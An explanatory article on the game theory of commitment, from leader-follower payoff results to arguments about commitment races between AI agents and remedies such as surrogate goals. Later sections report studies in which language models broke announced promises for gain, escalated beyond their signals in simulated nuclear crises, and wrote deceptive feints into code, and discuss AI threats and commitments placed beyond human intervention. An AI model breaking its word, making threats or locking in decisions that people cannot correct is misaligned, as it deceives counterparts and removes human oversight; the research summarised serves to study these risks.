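Leonardos and Melolidakis showed that an optimal commitment must be mixed if it beats every Nash payoff, so such a commitment is almost always unstable. But the leader needs it only to get the full gain. In the quality game, he can raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by committing to good service, because buying is then the customer's only best reply. He needs to approach the point where the customer is indifferent only to gain the last half unit.

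### How much the leader can gain

The gain is very large in the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, each traveller receives that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, but the traveller who made it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each wants to undercut the other by one, and in the only Nash equilibrium both claim 2.

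Leonardos and Melolidakis calculate that a leader should commit to claiming 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability. The follower replies with 99, and both get 98⅓ on average. She would do just as well by claiming 98 or 97, but his payoff would then fall to 97 or 95⅔. If he prefers to avoid the tie, he can commit to 100. Her only best reply is then 99, and he gets 97, so even a pure commitment that doesn't depend on how she breaks ties secures nearly all the gain.

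Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014), in *On the value of commitment*, measured the gain as the ratio of the leader's payoff with commitment to the payoff without it, both in extreme cases and on average over randomly drawn games. The ratio has no upper limit. For example, if the provider in the quality game gets a tiny positive amount, instead of 1, when he offers bad service and the customer stays away, that amount becomes his Nash payoff, but he still gets 5/2 as leader.

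The leader gains nothing from committing in zero-sum games. Leonardos and Melolidakis extend this to games in which a player who raises his own payoff by changing strategy never raises his opponent's, and a change that doesn't affect his own payoff doesn't affect hers either. In these games the leader gets his Nash payoff, which is also the most he can guarantee himself whatever his opponent does.

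### Leading compared with following

A leader can gain from commitment and still get no more than the follower, or no more than he would get as the follower. Von Stengel and Zamir's 2004 report includes a three-by-three game with one variable payoff, *d*. Each player's Nash payoff is 2. When the leader commits, he gets 5/2 and the follower gets 3 − *d*/2. If *d* is below 1, she gains more than he does. If *d* is between 1 and 2, she gains less, and if it is above 2, she gets less than in simultaneous play.

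Commitment can affect the follower differently in two games with the same leader payoffs. In the quality game, the customer gets 1 both in simultaneous play and when the provider commits to his half-half mixture. Conitzer uses a game with the same leader payoffs, but the follower gets 1 if her action matches the leader's and 0 otherwise. In simultaneous play, she can predict his dominant action, so she always matches it and gets 1. When he commits to a half-half mixture, she matches his action only half the time and gets 1/2.

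Leonardos and Melolidakis studied generic two-by-two games in which the leader does best with a commitment that is not part of any Nash equilibrium. They found that the follower loses from this commitment exactly when her Nash payoff is higher than the most she can guarantee herself whatever the leader plays. In Conitzer's game she can guarantee only 1/2, by tossing a coin. In the quality game the customer can guarantee her Nash payoff of 1 by never buying, so the leader's commitment cannot make her worse off.

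For many symmetric duopolies, von Stengel found a sharper result in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (2010). The follower gets either more than the leader or less than in simultaneous play. This holds if there is only one symmetric Nash equilibrium and a firm that replies optimally always gains, or always loses, when its rival's choice goes up.

In Stackelberg's chip market, the follower earns less than it would in simultaneous play, because the leader makes more chips and each firm's profit falls as its rival's output rises.

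Competition on price can favour the follower. Suppose two firms have no costs and each sells 42 − 2*p* + *p*′ units, where *p* is its own price and *p*′ its rival's. In simultaneous play both charge 14 and earn 392. If one firm leads, it charges 15 and its rival replies with 14.25. The leader earns 393.75, slightly more than before, but the follower earns about 406.

The follower must earn more than the leader here because it sets the lower price. A firm can earn more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one. The leader earns at most what a firm can earn against the follower's price, and the follower earns the most that a firm can earn against the leader's higher price. So each firm would rather lead than choose simultaneously, but would most like to follow.

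## From the theorem to commitment races between AI agents

Writers on AI cite the theorem mainly to explain why being able to commit is valuable. A separate argument, made without citing the theorem, is that this ability could draw AI agents into a commitment race. In such a race, each agent gains by committing before the other, so both commit earlier than is good for them.

### Where writing on AI cites the theorem

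*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) surveys the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does well. The survey cites the theorem's bound on *H*, the highest leader payoff, as the reason so many learning setups make one party the leader. For example, when a company trains a model on human feedback, the designer fixes a way of scoring answers, and the model then learns to give answers that score well.

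The survey illustrates the size of the gain with a game like Conitzer's, in which the follower wants to match the leader's action. The leader gets 2 in the simultaneous game and 3.5 by committing to even odds. The survey concludes that a leader who cannot randomise "captures none" of this gain, but its formula contradicts that. A leader who commits to playing his dominant action with a probability *p* below one half gets 3 + *p*. Committing to the pure strategy *p* = 0 therefore raises his payoff from 2 to 3, which is two-thirds of the gain.

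Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, cite the theorem to support the claim that the ability to commit, if used carefully, "generally strictly empowers" the agent that has it. That goes further than the theorem, which allows a gain of zero, as in matching pennies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the theorem more exactly, saying that it compares the payoffs under optimal commitment with those from Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and leadership with the roles reversed. They also ask what a leader can gain by promising payments that depend on the outcome, in addition to committing.

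### The argument for a race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats. An agent that commits first can therefore "massively control" one that commits later. An agent commits "first" in this sense if it settles its own commitment before it learns about the other's, regardless of clock time.

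The argument needs four premises:

- AI agents can bind themselves, and other agents can see that they have done so.
- Leading is better than playing the simultaneous game.
- Leading is better than following.
- Either agent could be the first to commit.

If all four hold, each agent has a reason to commit quickly. Two agents that commit before seeing each other's commitments may lock in incompatible demands.

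The theorem shows only that leading is at least as good as simultaneous play. It does not compare leading with following. Two firms competing on price, for example, would each most prefer to follow, so they would have a reason to wait rather than race. The theorem also assumes that it is already settled who leads.

Many of Kokotajlo's examples are threats, which are conditional commitments because the threatener's action depends on the victim's. The theorem can cover a threat if the leader acts last and "harm her if she refuses" is one of his strategies in the game. It cannot cover a commitment that depends on the other player's commitment, because the follower in the theorem does not commit to anything.

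### When both players can commit

Chicken, one of Kokotajlo's examples, shows how much changes when either player may lead. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are invented, and the calculation is only an illustration.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The simultaneous game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also has a symmetric equilibrium in which each driver swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 2. If only one driver can commit, he commits to going straight, for instance by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves and he gets 4.

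Now suppose both drivers have this option and simultaneously choose between committing to go straight and waiting. A driver who waits sees whether the other has committed, and swerves if so. If both wait, they play the symmetric equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of 2.

| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Wait | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If the other driver commits with probability *q*, committing gives 4(1 − *q*) on average and waiting gives *q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*. These are equal when *q* is 2/3, so in the symmetric equilibrium each driver commits two-thirds of the time and expects a payoff of only 4/3. Both commit 4/9 of the time, and they crash in about 47% of cases, compared with 25% when neither can commit.

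So the option to commit, which cannot hurt a sole leader, hurts both drivers when both have it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because choosing whether to commit is itself a simultaneous game. It has the same structure as Chicken, with waiting in place of swerving.

The loss arises only when the drivers have no way to settle who leads. If both know that one is faster, the faster one can commit while the other waits, and they get 4 and 1 without a crash. The loss also shrinks as the crash gets worse. If a crash gives each driver −8 instead of 0, each commits only about 12% of the time, and both commit in about 1.4% of cases. Each then expects about 2.6, which is less than the 2.8 each would get if neither could commit.

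This calculation shows why an agent might hurry, although it doesn't model time. A driver who could commit and be seen before the other had decided would get 4 instead of 4/3. He would give up a good deal, including time to think, to commit first.

### Whether AI agents can bind themselves

Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment "dual-use". It can help agents that have no other reason to trust each other. For example, an AI system might credibly commit to erasing private information, whereas a person cannot forget at will. But it also makes threats more effective. Victims of ransomware are more likely to pay if the hacker can guarantee to restore their data.

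Some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to machines. Hammond and colleagues compare this to Perimeter, the automated system the Soviet Union built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, such a system leaves little chance to correct a mistake.

In 2025, agents with commitment powers were judged to be not yet widespread. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes connecting agents to commitment devices that people already use, such as legal contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds money until the parties meet agreed conditions. Agents could also commit by showing each other their code. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this may fail if the other side cannot inspect all the code, or if the owner can change it afterward.

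Language models' announcements are not commitments in the theorem's sense, because the models can still break them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned models public promises in six one-shot games and then let them act privately. Frontier models readily broke the promises for their own gain. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents running on Llama models broke about 10% of their announced commitments in a game about a shared resource, but 98% in a game about splitting a restaurant bill. A rational opponent would give such announcements little weight, just as the customer in the quality game ignores the announcement of a provider who can still cut the quality.

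In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three AI models reasoned explicitly about commitment in 62% to 85% of games. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than its signals in 70% of cases.

AI agents behave very differently when they can make binding commitments. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which all players do better if all cooperate but each is tempted to defect. On a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7% without any mechanism. They reached about 70% when they could delegate their choice to a mediator with a published plan, and 80% when they could sign binding contracts about payments.

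The agents in *CoopEval* proposed the contracts and voted on which to use. No agent gained by committing before the others, so the experiment supports joint commitment but does not test whether agents would race to commit first.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the dangerous case, with 379 Chicken scenarios drawn from AI risks. On average, the 15 models tested chose the action that was best for the two sides together in 77% of these scenarios, with individual models ranging from 36% to 92%. Across all the games in the study, mediation improved outcomes more than the other interventions tested, including commitment devices. But here too the two sides choose simultaneously, so neither can lead.

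### Commitments that depend on the other side's

In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment is useless. In *CoopEval*'s version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. The follower defects whatever the leader commits to, so the leader does best by committing to defect, which gives him 1, his Nash payoff. If he could commit to cooperating only if the follower does, she would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she would cooperate.

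Agents can make such commitments through programs that read each other's code before acting. In Chicken, each agent might submit a program that swerves if the other program is an exact copy and otherwise goes straight. If both submit this program, both swerve and get 3 each. An agent that switches to a different program gets at most 1, because its opponent goes straight. So neither gains by switching, and both do better than in the symmetric equilibrium of the ordinary game.

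This solution is brittle. If the two agents write the same idea in slightly different code, their programs fail to recognise each other, and both agents go straight and crash. The solution also requires the agents to choose their programs simultaneously. If one agent locks in "always go straight" and shows this before the other has chosen, it still wins, because the other's best response is to swerve.

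Programs that look for a proof of what the opponent will do can cooperate without being identical. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs, some written by an AI agent, of the outcome for every pairing in a library of eight programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs themselves. Agents instructed to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not do much better than their opponents. In a separate test, the best model predicted correctly about 88% of the time whether a program would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. At that accuracy, a commitment made in code is observed with noise, though newer models may read code better.

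Agents may also be unwilling to show their code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that having to reveal strategies or source code may make conditional commitments impractical.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops the assumption that the agents choose their programs simultaneously. Each agent can bind itself in steps before bargaining starts. For example, it can commit early to never accepting less than half and settle the rest after more thought. Because its final program can respond to the other agent's, it does not have to choose between making a rigid demand and conceding to whoever committed first.

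An agent in this model can also refuse to learn what the other has committed to. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his demand, he can't influence her by making it early. Alice can use the time to prepare a better program. DiGiovanni notes the risk that Bob may try the same thing. The model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information. It does not assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, so their demands may still be incompatible.

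### Making a clash less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, considers such a clash in its April 2026 research agenda. In its example, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each takes time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either sees the other's.

The Center's proposed remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, two AIs might agree to make the same demands as before, but to simulate a war if bargaining fails and accept the result instead of fighting. They don't have to agree on what is fair, which matters because in Kokotajlo's example of disaster, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying.

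Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent's owner cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business. The owner makes his agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the business suffers no harm if he carries out the threat.

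Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test four ways of giving language models this goal. Telling the model to adopt it worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a procedure that first translates the surrogate threat into the ordinary one and then asks the model, in a fresh context, to respond. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. For a surrogate goal to work, the rival must also believe that the agent cares about the burnt money.

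Making a clash less harmful may also encourage agents to risk one. In the Chicken illustration, suppose that two drivers who both commit get 1 each instead of 0, the same as a driver gets by giving way to one who commits. If both still committed two-thirds of the time, each would expect about 1.78 instead of 1.33. But if the other driver commits with probability *q*, committing now gives 4 − 3*q* and waiting gives 2 − *q*, so committing is better unless the other driver is certain to commit. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both always commit and each gets 1, less than the original 1.33.

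The Center recognises this danger. One condition it considers is that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the arrangement. It is still studying when agents would accept such terms, and whether they might insist on different improvements and so recreate the original dispute. The Center also thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments, which would be a reason to act early.

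### Whether agents would really hurry

Kokotajlo argues in his post that even highly capable agents may commit unwisely, because they face pressure to commit before they have finished thinking, when they may be less wise than they would later become. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner.

Another objection is that people rarely carry out threats that would hurt them too. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could bind itself just by changing its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. A further objection is that any AI foolish enough to join such a race would be too foolish to do harm. Kokotajlo replies that we can hope so but should not count on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

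*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) disputes that agents must commit quickly. If agents learn of each other's commitments by simulating each other, each can think for as long as it likes, provided that it settles its own commitment before it looks at the other's. Two agents dividing a pie might each claim about half and commit to destroying some of the other's share if their claims overlap. In the post's example, both claim 51% and end up with 47%, so a small misjudgement leaves each only three percentage points below an even split.

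Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the scheme. An agent may do better by adding an exception for opponents that made a rigid demand before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to them gains something and doesn't seem to encourage such demands. But if agents reason this way, those that make rigid demands early, without thinking, win after all, and the race may return. The author still thought the scheme could stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster. That helps when agents divide something like a pie, where demands can overlap slightly, but not in Chicken, where two drivers who have both committed to going straight will crash.
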